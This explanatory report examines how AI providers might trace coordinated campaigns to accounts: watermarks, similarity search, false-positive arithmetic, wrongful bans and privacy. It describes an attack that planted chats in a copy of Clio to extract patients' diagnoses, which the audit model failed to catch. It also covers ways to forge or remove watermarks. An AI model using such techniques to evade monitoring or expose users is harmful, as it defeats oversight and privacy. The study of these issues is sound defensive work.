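The sentence marks tested so far are too weak for this many accounts. SemField-PL's texts from OPT-1.3B scored 4.6 on average before rewriting and 3.2 after, both below the 5.6 needed. Gumma and colleagues also tested 100 keys, each standing for a different provider. The correct key detected 99.5% of its own texts, and each unrelated key detected 1.07%. At that rate, a provider that gave each of a million accounts its own key would wrongly match each text to more than 10,000 accounts.

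In another design, the provider uses a single key and writes an account number into the text as a string of bits. Twenty bits are enough for a million accounts, and the provider doesn't have to test a million keys. But in a 400-token text, only about 20 tokens carry each bit, and one wrong bit could point to another customer. The provider can add extra bits to detect and correct errors, but that requires more text.

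Even a correct match identifies only an account, and as with retrieval, someone other than its owner may have been using it.

### Texts that combine several accounts' outputs

A published text may contain material from several accounts, which dilutes each account's watermark. For example, a 400-token article might consist of two unaltered halves from different accounts. With either account's key, the provider finds 120 favoured tokens in that account's half and about 50 in the other. The total is 170, compared with 100 expected by chance. This gives a z-score of 8.1 for each key, so the provider can identify both accounts.

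If ten accounts contribute 40 tokens each, each key yields only about 114 favoured tokens and the score falls to 1.6, so no single account stands out. But a provider that has already linked the ten accounts can add up their counts. The total is 1,140 favoured tokens, compared with 1,000 expected by chance, which gives a score of 5.1. Linking accounts can therefore reveal a watermark that is undetectable when the provider tests one account at a time. As with combined retrieval matches, the provider has to choose the group before looking at the scores.

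Cryptographers studied a similar problem long before language models, when publishers wanted to trace pirated copies to the customers who leaked them. A fingerprinting code gives each customer a different string of bits, designed so that a mixture of several strings still points to at least one of the customers involved. In 2003, Gábor Tardos constructed such a code and showed that its length has to grow with the square of the number of colluding customers, but only with the logarithm of the total number of customers.

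Protecting against ten colluding accounts instead of two therefore takes about 25 times as many bits. At a 1% risk of error, increasing the customer base from a million to 100 million takes only about 25% more bits. Aloni Cohen, Alexander Hoover and Gabe Schoenbach applied codes of this kind to language models in 2024. Their design needs a longer excerpt to trace a user or a member of a colluding group than to recognise the model. A newspaper comment is unlikely to be long enough for tracing.

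### Short and predictable texts

The model's tram sentence has 21 words. If each counts as one token and 13 are favoured, the score is 3.9, just below the threshold even without editing. The 16-word paraphrase, with 6 favoured, scores 1.2. Sentence marks don't solve this problem. With SemField, choosing the best of 64 candidates for a one-sentence comment would produce an average score of at most about 2.3, below the 1% threshold of about 2.56 in the tests.

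Combining comments helps with watermarks, as it did with retrieval. Twenty paraphrased comments of 21 tokens each contain 420 tokens, and if 35% are favoured, their joint score is 4.7. With a user-specific watermark, the comments have to come from the same account or from accounts the provider has already linked.

A watermark also needs text where more than one word could come next. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". If the model gives the right word a probability of 99% and an alternative favoured by the watermark 1%, multiplying the alternative's weight by 4.5 raises its probability to only about 4%. Factual passages and code therefore carry weaker marks than essays. Google DeepMind (2024) says SynthID works best on longer responses and on tasks that allow varied answers, such as writing an essay.

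Detection also depends on how much of the text the model chose. If a resident asks Claude to correct only the grammar in her letter, there may be too few changes for the watermark to be detected. If she writes the letter in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though the opinions are hers. Anthropic says the test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

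### Forged and missing marks

Someone who learned enough of a watermark's pattern could put it into text that the model never produced. A forged ordinary mark could make a threatening letter appear to come from Claude. A forged user-specific mark would be worse because it could incriminate a particular customer. In a study of ways to mark AI text, the European Commission (2026) treats how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of a technique's reliability.

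A provider can use its records to check whether a watermark is forged. If the mark is genuine, the archive should contain a matching output, and the account identified by the key should have been active before the text appeared. A missing match proves nothing if the provider deleted the output or never stored it, so a provider without an archive has little evidence to show that a mark is forged.

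Restricting access to the detector probably makes a watermark harder to learn, because fewer people can test texts, but it also limits who can check an accusation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, media and researchers. A newspaper could apply for access, but a resident whose letter it rejected as AI-generated could not easily repeat the test.

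Many AI-written texts carry no watermark. An ordinary watermark depends on the software that runs the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn the watermark off. Some designs put the mark into the model itself. GaussMark adds a secret pattern of small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In Dao and colleagues' tests, it detected 99.4% of marked texts with the usual threshold and 89.4% with a stricter one. Such a design helps only if the company that releases the model uses it.

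A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The text might come from an unmarked model, from another company's model whose mark requires a different key to detect, or from a marked model whose output someone edited heavily. A provider that tests only for its own watermark can't tell these cases apart.

### Who marks text now

Three large providers have introduced text watermarks:

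| Provider | Method | Which text carries the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through the API and cloud partners |
| OpenAI | textGrain | API customers who opt in; a rollout in the EU began in autumn 2026 |

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Google tested its watermarking method on nearly twenty million live responses. Anthropic marks the output of every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026, and users cannot turn the mark off. It also marks the output of many older models, but warns that the mark may be unreliable on some of them when customers change certain generation settings.

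OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU within weeks, and by November it was rolling the watermark out to Codex. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. The company is opening its detector to researchers first. If the tram firm used ChatGPT outside the EU, or the API without opting in, its comments would probably carry no watermark.

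### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is the main reason for this year's launches. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form and to make it detectable as artificial. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and that providers can be penalised for breaching it. Freshfields adds that systems already on the market had until 2 December. The mark only has to show that a text is artificial, so a provider can comply by using the same watermark for every customer.

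The code of practice is voluntary and describes one way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including Meta, Microsoft and the three companies in the table. Signatories commit to marking their content, but their text may not carry a watermark yet.

For images and sound, the code usually calls for at least two kinds of marking, such as a watermark and signed metadata (information attached to the file). Free-form text loses its metadata when someone copies it, so a watermark alone is enough for texts longer than 200 tokens.

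Providers that sign must also offer a detector, which in principle has to be free. Regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers get free access without volume limits. By 2 February 2027, the detectors must work together, for example through a standard interface or a shared service. An investigator could then check a suspicious article without approaching each company separately.

The code is much less demanding about fingerprinting and logging, the measures that could help connect a text to an account. Its first draft required them "where necessary", according to Freshfields. Mondaq describes an earlier version that let providers rely on them when neither metadata nor watermarks worked reliably, and gives text as an example. The final code makes both optional, and PLMJ notes that the code describes fingerprinting as better suited to sound and images.

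## Judging whether a link is real

Every method gives a provider a list of accounts that may belong to a campaign. Before acting on the list, the provider needs to know how many of those accounts are innocent, and it can't work that out from the method's error rate alone.

### How an accurate test can be mostly wrong

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 2,000 of them belong to campaigns. Its test catches 90% of the campaign accounts and flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

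| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In campaigns | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Innocent | 9,998,000 | 9,998 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 11,798 |

Of the 11,798 flagged accounts, 1,800 belong to the campaign and the rest are innocent, so the precision is 15%. Catching all 2,000 campaign accounts would raise precision only to 17%. To reach 90%, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 50,000.

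The cause is the base rate, the share of tested accounts that belong to campaigns. If the provider ran the same test on 1,000 accounts, half of which belonged to campaigns, it would flag 450 of the 500 campaign accounts and probably no more than one innocent account. A test that is useless for searching all customers can therefore work well on a short list of suspects.

A provider needs a lot of data to show that a false positive rate is as low as one in 50,000. If a test flags none of $n$ innocent accounts, the provider can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/n$, so it would need about 150,000 accounts that it knows to be innocent. A small test can leave a much higher rate possible. In *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial tool for detecting harmful text, the tool flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English messages in each of three categories. That result is still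 compatible with a false positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful.

Repeating a test produces more false alarms. If the provider ran its 0.1% test every week and the errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of innocent customers, or 500,000 people, at least once a year. In practice the test would probably flag the same unusual customers repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but they would be under constant suspicion. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a way to catch people copying a model, warns that an error rate per query can understate the risk to heavy users. In its simulations, students asking rapid questions before an exam came closest to a false alarm, with a 95th-percentile suspicion score of 0.57 against a threshold of 0.6.

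### Half a trillion pairs

To link accounts to each other, the provider has to test pairs of accounts, and $n$ accounts form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one pair in a billion would still produce about 500 false links. With 10 million accounts, it would produce about 50,000.

Most of these false links would join two accounts with no other connections, which an investigator could dismiss quickly. False links that involve a large group do more harm. Two groups of 20,000 accounts, each the size of the largest proxy network Anthropic described, have 400 million pairs between them. At an error rate of one in a billion pairs, the expected number of false links between the groups is 0.4, giving a 33% chance of at least one. A single false link would make software that groups all connected accounts report one network of 40,000. For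 two groups of 40 accounts each, the chance of a false link is about one in 600,000.

Even an error rate of a few in a million can ruin the whole graph. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 that when random links join a large set of points, one giant group appears once the points average more than one link each. With a million accounts, an error rate of two in a million gives each account an average of two false links, which puts about 80% of all accounts in the same group.

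Requiring two links before merging the groups of 20,000 would lower the chance of a false merger from 33% to 6% if the errors were independent. They often aren't, because one shared network exit can create hundreds of false links at once. A safer rule requires links of different kinds to a minimum share of the smaller group's accounts. The software should also record which links caused each merger, so that investigators can separate the groups again if they disprove a link.

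### Where false links come from

Random errors are the easier problem. Most false links probably have a cause that also makes them look convincing:

| Source | What the accounts share | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| School class | Sign-up times, network, assignment | Whether the activity stops at the deadline |
| Company | Network, devices, scripted prompts | Whether the accounts belong to named staff |
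| Reseller | Card, network exit, opening instructions | Whether the customers' own requests have anything in common |
| Public template or tool | Long identical prompts | Whether anyone can download it |
| Evaluation run | Test questions, synchronized activity | Whether the questions come from a published test |
| The model itself | Similar answers | What the model gives a new account that sends the same prompt |

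Shared tools can mislead even experienced investigators, because two accounts that send the same framework's prompts may belong to unrelated people who downloaded the same software. Anthropic reports that freely available hacking frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the set-up behind a suspected state-sponsored campaign of 2025. It also says that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

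Even when an alarm is correct, most of the accounts it points to can be innocent. In the chat logs that Khilar used, about 0.25% of ordinary accounts sent the same kind of maths questions as the planted campaigns, so a service with 100,000 accounts would have about 250 such accounts. Khilar calculates that a monitor that could count these accounts, but not tell which were colluding, would need more than about 14 extra ones to detect a campaign over twelve weeks. If a campaign added 14, it would make up only about 5% of the 264 accounts.

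### When a model gives strangers the same answer

The model can make unrelated customers look coordinated. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They sent each one 50 times to more than 70 models and compared the answers' embeddings. They report results for 25 of the models in detail.

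When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Sometimes even the wording matched. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

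A provider that treated a similarity of 0.8 as evidence of a link would connect many customers who had only asked for the same thing. It could also match a comment to one of its own customers when another company's model had written it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what the results imply about creativity. They reproduced the high similarity, averaging 0.805 on their own set of models, but argue that much of it comes from answering the same request. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

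This criticism implies that tracing is even harder. If 500 residents each ask for a letter against the tram, there are 124,750 pairs of letters to compare. At a rate of 20%, about 25,000 pairs would score above 0.8 even if every letter made a different argument. The true figure would probably be lower because residents would word their requests differently, whereas the experiments repeated the same request.

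Neither study measured how similar people's own answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that most submissions came from language models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found models' answers to standard creativity tasks resemble each other substantially more than people's do. A provider that sets its threshold using only human writing may therefore set it too low and wrongly link residents who used a model to help write sincere letters. The calibration set should include model outputs that innocent customers requested on the same subject.

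Shared wording is better evidence of a link than shared meaning. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. Two answers from the same model to the same request had an average embedding similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning, of about 0.90. They scored only about 0.16 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences from 0 to 1. If two long comments share most of their wording, a shared request is therefore usually not enough to explain it. Very short texts, such as mottos, can match for that reason alone.

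### Which error rates stay the same

For some watermarks, a provider can calculate the chance of a false match from the design alone. The provider still needs to check the result against real text, because a fixed key can produce more false matches than calculated on some kinds of writing, and testing many customers' keys multiplies the risk.

A similarity threshold has no such formula, so the provider has to measure the threshold's error rate, and the result holds only for text like the sample tested. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives an extreme example from a related field, the detection of malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. One detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. On harmless data returned by agents' software tools, it flagged 30% in one collection and 67% in another.

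The error rate can also drift as models change. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues used, the average distance (one minus similarity) between different companies' answers fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

A change that small can matter near a threshold. Suppose the similarity scores of innocent pairs follow a normal curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.85 flags 0.13% of these pairs. If the average rises to 0.72, the same threshold flags 0.47%, more than three times as many.

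Whether different models' answers are becoming more alike depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 the embedding distance between different models' answers fell by 10%, but the distance grew by 9.6% when answers were compared sentence by sentence. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. A provider searching its own archive should therefore expect more accidental matches with newer models and recalibrate its thresholds after each release.

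| Method | How the provider learns the false positive rate | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical traces | Counts how many unrelated accounts share them | Resellers, shared networks, stolen keys |
| Query monitoring | Scores past weeks without a known campaign | New subjects, terms and deadlines |
| Near-duplicate search | Tests unrelated texts of similar length | Slogans, quotations, templates |
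| Retrieval by meaning | Tests innocent texts on the same subject | New models, a larger archive, a local controversy |
| Watermark | Calculates it where the design allows, then checks it on unmarked text | A poorly suited key, repetitive text, more keys |

### Confirming a link

A second kind of evidence can greatly increase precision. Suppose the provider runs another test on its 11,798 flagged accounts, and this test catches 60% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. About 1,080 campaign accounts and 100 innocent accounts remain, so precision rises from 15% to 92%. But if the same cause, such as a reseller's template, triggers both tests, the second might flag 30% of the innocent accounts that the first had flagged. Precision would then be only 26%. Investigators should therefore combine kinds of evidence that are unlikely to share an innocent explanation, such as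 a payment record and a match with a published post.

The next step is to test the link on evidence that investigators didn't use to find it. If they grouped the tram firm's accounts by payment and prompts, they can write down a prediction about the posting times before looking at them, such as that comments usually appear within a day of the matching output. They should then check the prediction against the firm's accounts and against, say, 100 groups of unrelated local accounts that also wrote about the tram. If eight of the unrelated groups fit the prediction as well as the firm's accounts do, the posting times are weak evidence of a link.

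A person should review the result before any serious action, ideally without seeing the software's score. Reviewers who have seen a 99% confidence score may look for reasons to agree. Mixing a few control groups of innocent accounts into their cases shows how often they make false accusations. Reviewers also need to see evidence against the link, including gaps, different writing habits and ordinary uses of the accounts.

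The investigators then need to write down how confident they are in each claim. "These accounts have one operator", "this company is the operator" and "the accounts broke the rules" are separate claims that may deserve different levels of confidence. Words alone are ambiguous, so each level should have a numerical range. For instance, the US intelligence community's analytic standard uses "very likely" for probabilities of 80 to 95%. The investigators should also record the best innocent explanation and the evidence that would change their conclusion.

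In its September report, Anthropic describes several clusters of criminal activity by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The clusters appeared to have their own tools and methods, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were part of one operation. Similar aims are weaker evidence than a shared card, since many unrelated criminals steal data for ransom. They may support a claim that people belong to the same loose collective, but they don't show that one person controls all the accounts.

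### Matching the action to the evidence

How much confidence a provider needs depends on what it plans to do. Let $p$ be the probability that an account belongs to the campaign, $b$ the harm prevented by acting if it does, and $c$ the harm done by acting if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when:

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a correct ban prevents, the provider should ban only when $p$ is above 90%. At a precision of 15%, the provider should take only steps whose harm to an innocent customer is less than about a sixth of the benefit of stopping a guilty one.

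| Action | Reasonable grounds | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One unusual signal | Closer scrutiny of their data |
| Limit | Two independent signals | Slower or restricted service |
| Verify identity | A likely link that still has a plausible innocent explanation | Having to show a document, which some people can't do |
| Ban | A very likely link, evidence of misuse and human review | Loss of the account and perhaps of work stored in it |

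A company may have hundreds of legitimate accounts, so a link between accounts is not in itself an offence. When the harm is severe, as in an attack on a hospital, $b$ is so large that a temporary suspension may be justified at a much lower probability, provided someone reviews it within hours.

Providers already use several of these steps. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits and termination, and says the company considers the severity of a violation and any repeat violations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a risk score that Anthropic applied to 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. It measures how serious the misuse is, so a provider would need a separate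 measure of its confidence that two accounts are linked.

Identity checks can clear up some doubtful cases. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and says customers may see the request during routine integrity checks. This could show that thirty linked accounts belong to thirty pupils, but it can't rule out an operator who paid thirty people to verify accounts. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost access after verifying with Russian documents. If these complaints are accurate, a customer could prove their identity and still be banned for other reasons.

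### What appeals reveal about wrongful bans

Anthropic (2026) publishes the number of bans and appeals for each half-year. These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how often Anthropic wrongly links accounts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
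| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Bans have risen more than sixteenfold since Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Successful appeals have risen faster than appeals. Anthropic (2025) counted 1,500 overturned bans in late 2024, or 4.2% of appeals. Anthropic (2026) counted 1,700 in late 2025, or 3.3%. The number was 42,000, or 10.6%, in the first half of 2026.

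The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans in that period, but most banned users never appealed. If those users were wrongly banned at the same rate as appeals succeeded, the total number of wrongful bans would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but some will have given up or opened another account. Reviewers may also have rejected valid appeals. A provider could get a much better estimate by re-examining a random sample of unappealed bans. If it checked 1,000 and found 50 mistakes, the true error rate for unappealed bans would probably be between 3.6% and 6.4%.

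A single fault can also affect many people at once. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended an unspecified number of accounts. The status log reproduced in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) shows that OpenAI declared the services recovered within three hours but was still finding affected users that evening.

In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) suggests that appealing early may have been a disadvantage. They claim that OpenAI rejected their appeal before it fixed the fault and that support could not reopen the case. An OpenAI representative replied that the company had banned the account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually. The representative also confirmed that support can't reverse a final decision or start a second review. Whoever is right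 about this account, that rule is risky when the provider later finds a fault in its detection.

If one of forty linked accounts wins an appeal because the link was false, the provider should check the other 39, including those whose owners appealed and lost. It can do this only if it recorded which evidence led to each ban. It should also tell customers enough to answer the accusation. An office manager who is told "Your account shares a payment card with banned accounts" can explain why the card is shared, but can't answer a notice that only cites "suspicious activity".

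People banned from a social platform can sometimes appeal to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent service, certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, that hears disputes about suspended accounts on six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. None of the six is an AI model provider. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* says more than three-quarters of the centre's early decisions went against the platforms. That figure includes rulings made for the user because a platform failed to send the disputed content, so it isn't an error rate.

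### Operators who come back

A banned operator may return with new accounts, sometimes within days. The share of accounts that belong to the operator is then higher among new sign-ups, which makes the test more precise. Suppose 10,000 people sign up in the tram firm's region during the week after the ban, and forty of those accounts belong to the firm. The test with 90% detection and 0.1% false positives would flag 36 of the firm's accounts and about 10 others, for a precision of 78% instead of 15%. That is still too low for automatic bans, but it gives investigators a short list to review.

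If the provider bans every known account at once and new accounts soon resume the same unfinished work, the timing is evidence that the old and new accounts have the same operator. Waiting to map the whole group before banning it may catch more accounts, but the campaign continues in the meantime.

A person who opens a new account after a wrongful ban looks just like a returning operator, because both use the same card and device as the banned account and resume its unfinished work. The software would correctly link the two accounts and might count the first ban as evidence for the second. The provider should therefore recheck whether the original ban was right before banning anyone for coming back.

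## What tracing costs in privacy

Nearly everyone whose data a provider goes through to find the tram firm has nothing to do with the firm. Tracing can cost these people privacy in four ways:

- The provider keeps conversations it could have deleted, so thieves, courts or a later owner of the company may get hold of them.
- Software or staff search the conversations. OpenAI relies on both automated systems and human reviewers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.
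- The results leak what a customer wrote to someone who shouldn't know it.
- A match unmasks an innocent author, such as a resident who criticises the council under a pen name.

| Method | Keeping | Searching | Leaking | Unmasking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical traces | Payment, device and network records, some needed for billing anyway | Software compares all accounts | A ban notice can reveal whom a customer shares a card with | Can connect one person's separate accounts |
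| Query monitoring | Weeks of prompts, or their embeddings | Software processes everyone's prompts | Descriptions of a group can include personal details | Writing habits can connect a new account to an old one |
| Near-duplicate search and retrieval | Everyone's outputs, or fingerprints of them | Every search covers all customers | A match confirms that a customer generated the text | Names the account behind an anonymous post |
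| Following leads | Records of the suspect accounts | Staff read a few accounts closely | Other companies receive the leads | Can identify the people who posted |
| Ordinary watermark | The key | Only the text under test | Shows that the author used a model | None |
| User-specific watermark | The keys and a record of who has which | Only the text under test | Shows that the author used a model | Names the account behind any long enough text |

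### Watermarks and anonymous authors

Suppose a clerk at the town hall learns that the mayor's cousin won the tram contract. She asks an AI model to turn her notes into an anonymous letter, and the newspaper publishes it. Anyone with access to the detector can test the letter for an ordinary watermark. A positive result might embarrass her, but it doesn't identify her account.

Suppose a woman uses a model to write a letter about her mayor and publishes it anonymously. With a user-specific watermark, the provider could trace the letter to her account even if it hadn't stored her chats, and the mayor's lawyers could ask a court to order that search. Deleting the chat wouldn't protect her, because the watermark is in the published letter. Retrieval, which compares the letter with stored outputs, could also identify her, but only until the provider deleted the output.

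The provider could limit this risk by destroying its record of which key belonged to which account after, say, 90 days, but it could then no longer trace the tram firm's older comments either. Destroying the record works only if the keys are random, because a provider that calculates each key from a master key and an account number can recalculate it for as long as it has both.

### Why hashes and embeddings are not anonymous

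A provider could delete its customers' texts and keep only the hashes or embeddings it needs for matching. This reduces what a thief can read directly, but it doesn't make the data anonymous.

Anyone who has the cryptographic hash of a text can check a guess at the text by hashing the guess and comparing the two, even though the hash can't be turned back into the text. Suppose a clinic uses the model for letters that differ only in the patient's name and diagnosis. For a town of 50,000 people and 200 possible diagnoses, there are 10 million possible letters, and a laptop can hash them all in under a minute. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents a thief who doesn't have the key from testing guesses, though the provider still can. MinHash and SimHash reveal more, because a guess that is only partly right produces a partly matching fingerprint.

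Embeddings are useful for tracing because they preserve the meaning of a text, but for the same reason they can reveal private information in it. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues trained a model that recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word from their embeddings. Longer texts are harder to recover exactly, but an approximate reconstruction can still include a name or mention an illness.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has proposed three criteria for anonymous data. As Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) summarises them, the data must not single out one person, match information about the same person held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. An index for tracing can't meet the second criterion, because its purpose is to match stored records with texts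 published elsewhere.

### What a public lookup service would reveal

A newspaper might want a website that checks whether a provider's model wrote a particular letter. If the website searched stored outputs, anyone could use it to learn about other people's conversations. For example, an employer who suspected a worker of drafting a complaint to the labour inspectorate could submit a likely version, and a match would confirm that some customer had generated something very similar.

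A service that returned a similarity score would reveal more than one that answered yes or no, because each score would show whether the latest guess was closer than the one before. Limiting the number of queries helps only a little. If each account were allowed ten queries a day, someone who knew all of a letter except one name could try 1,000 possible names in 100 days with one account, or in ten days with ten accounts.

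An ordinary watermark detector uses only the submitted text and a key, so its answer doesn't reveal whether the provider has stored a matching customer conversation. Providers can therefore offer the free detectors required by the EU code of practice without letting the public search their archives. A provider that searches its archive for investigators should limit who can request a search, require a minimum length for the submitted text, and check each match before releasing it.

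### How Clio groups conversations

Searching for a known text is only part of the work. A provider also needs to notice campaigns that nobody has reported, preferably without staff reading millions of chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this and for research on how people use Claude. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. In its research form, it works as follows:

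1. Extract features. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details. Ordinary software adds facts such as the number of messages.
2. Embed. The software turns one of the answers, such as the task, into an embedding.
3. Cluster. A method called k-means starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its conversations and repeats the process until the groups settle.
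4. Drop small clusters. The software discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
5. Summarise. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
6. Audit. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also checked Clio's handling of 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

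Clio has also exposed coordinated accounts. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster led staff to investigate and remove the accounts. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Clio also drew attention to several accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these prompts varied enough that simple text matching would miss them.

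The privacy protections are much weaker when Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement. Anthropic omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and staff can link results to individual accounts. Only a small authorised group can see the results, and Anthropic doesn't take automatic action based on clusters alone. But the privacy tests of the research version don't show how much private information an enforcement search exposes.

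### How much the summaries leaked

Even the research version can reveal what one person wrote. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that analysed 1,000 real chats from WildChat together with artificial medical chats. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could add chats to the data, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the published summaries. The attacker could decline to answer when the summaries gave no clear result.

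| Models running the copy of Clio | Patients for whom the attack gave an answer | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The researchers extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, but the rate was much lower with the Claude models for which Anthropic had designed Clio. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of all patients. When the attack gave an answer, the attacker could rely on it more than on a guess.

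Larger samples offered more protection but did not eliminate the risk. In a further test on Claude models, where the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. The answers were still always correct at the largest size.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the final audit separately on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half the best possible privacy score. The auditing models' stated reasons were often that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common facts, although together those facts were enough to recognise the patient.

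When the researchers reported this kind of attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and commented on its feasibility. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

### The August 2026 audit

Anthropic then gave outside researchers access to the results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies designed by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed one study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups received descriptions and counts but never the conversations themselves, and Anthropic published the results.

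Before publication, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the results, $1,000 in Claude credits, and two weeks to try to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool because the cluster's description echoed the tool's own wording. Anthropic didn't consider this a privacy violation, but plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

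Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's sampling dates only afterwards, randomly selects conversations from a very large pool, and has staff review every description. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that the audit didn't consider such an attacker. The specialists also worked from finished results, so their failure to identify anyone provides little evidence about planted conversations.

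Random selection is probably Anthropic's best defence. If a study drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, each conversation would have a 0.25% chance of selection, and the summaries can't leak a conversation that wasn't selected. An attacker targeting one person would almost always fail, though one who targeted thousands of people might succeed with a few.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions to leave out private details. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of conversations that are identical except for one conversation, and let $M$ be the analysis. For every set of possible results $S$:

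$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon=1$, adding a conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether the conversation was in the data.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's counterpart to Clio, which applies this rule to the whole process. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several such systems, explains the main steps. A language model extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation, and a differentially private method groups the conversations. Urania then counts the keywords in each group, adds random noise to the counts, and uses the most common keywords to describe the group.

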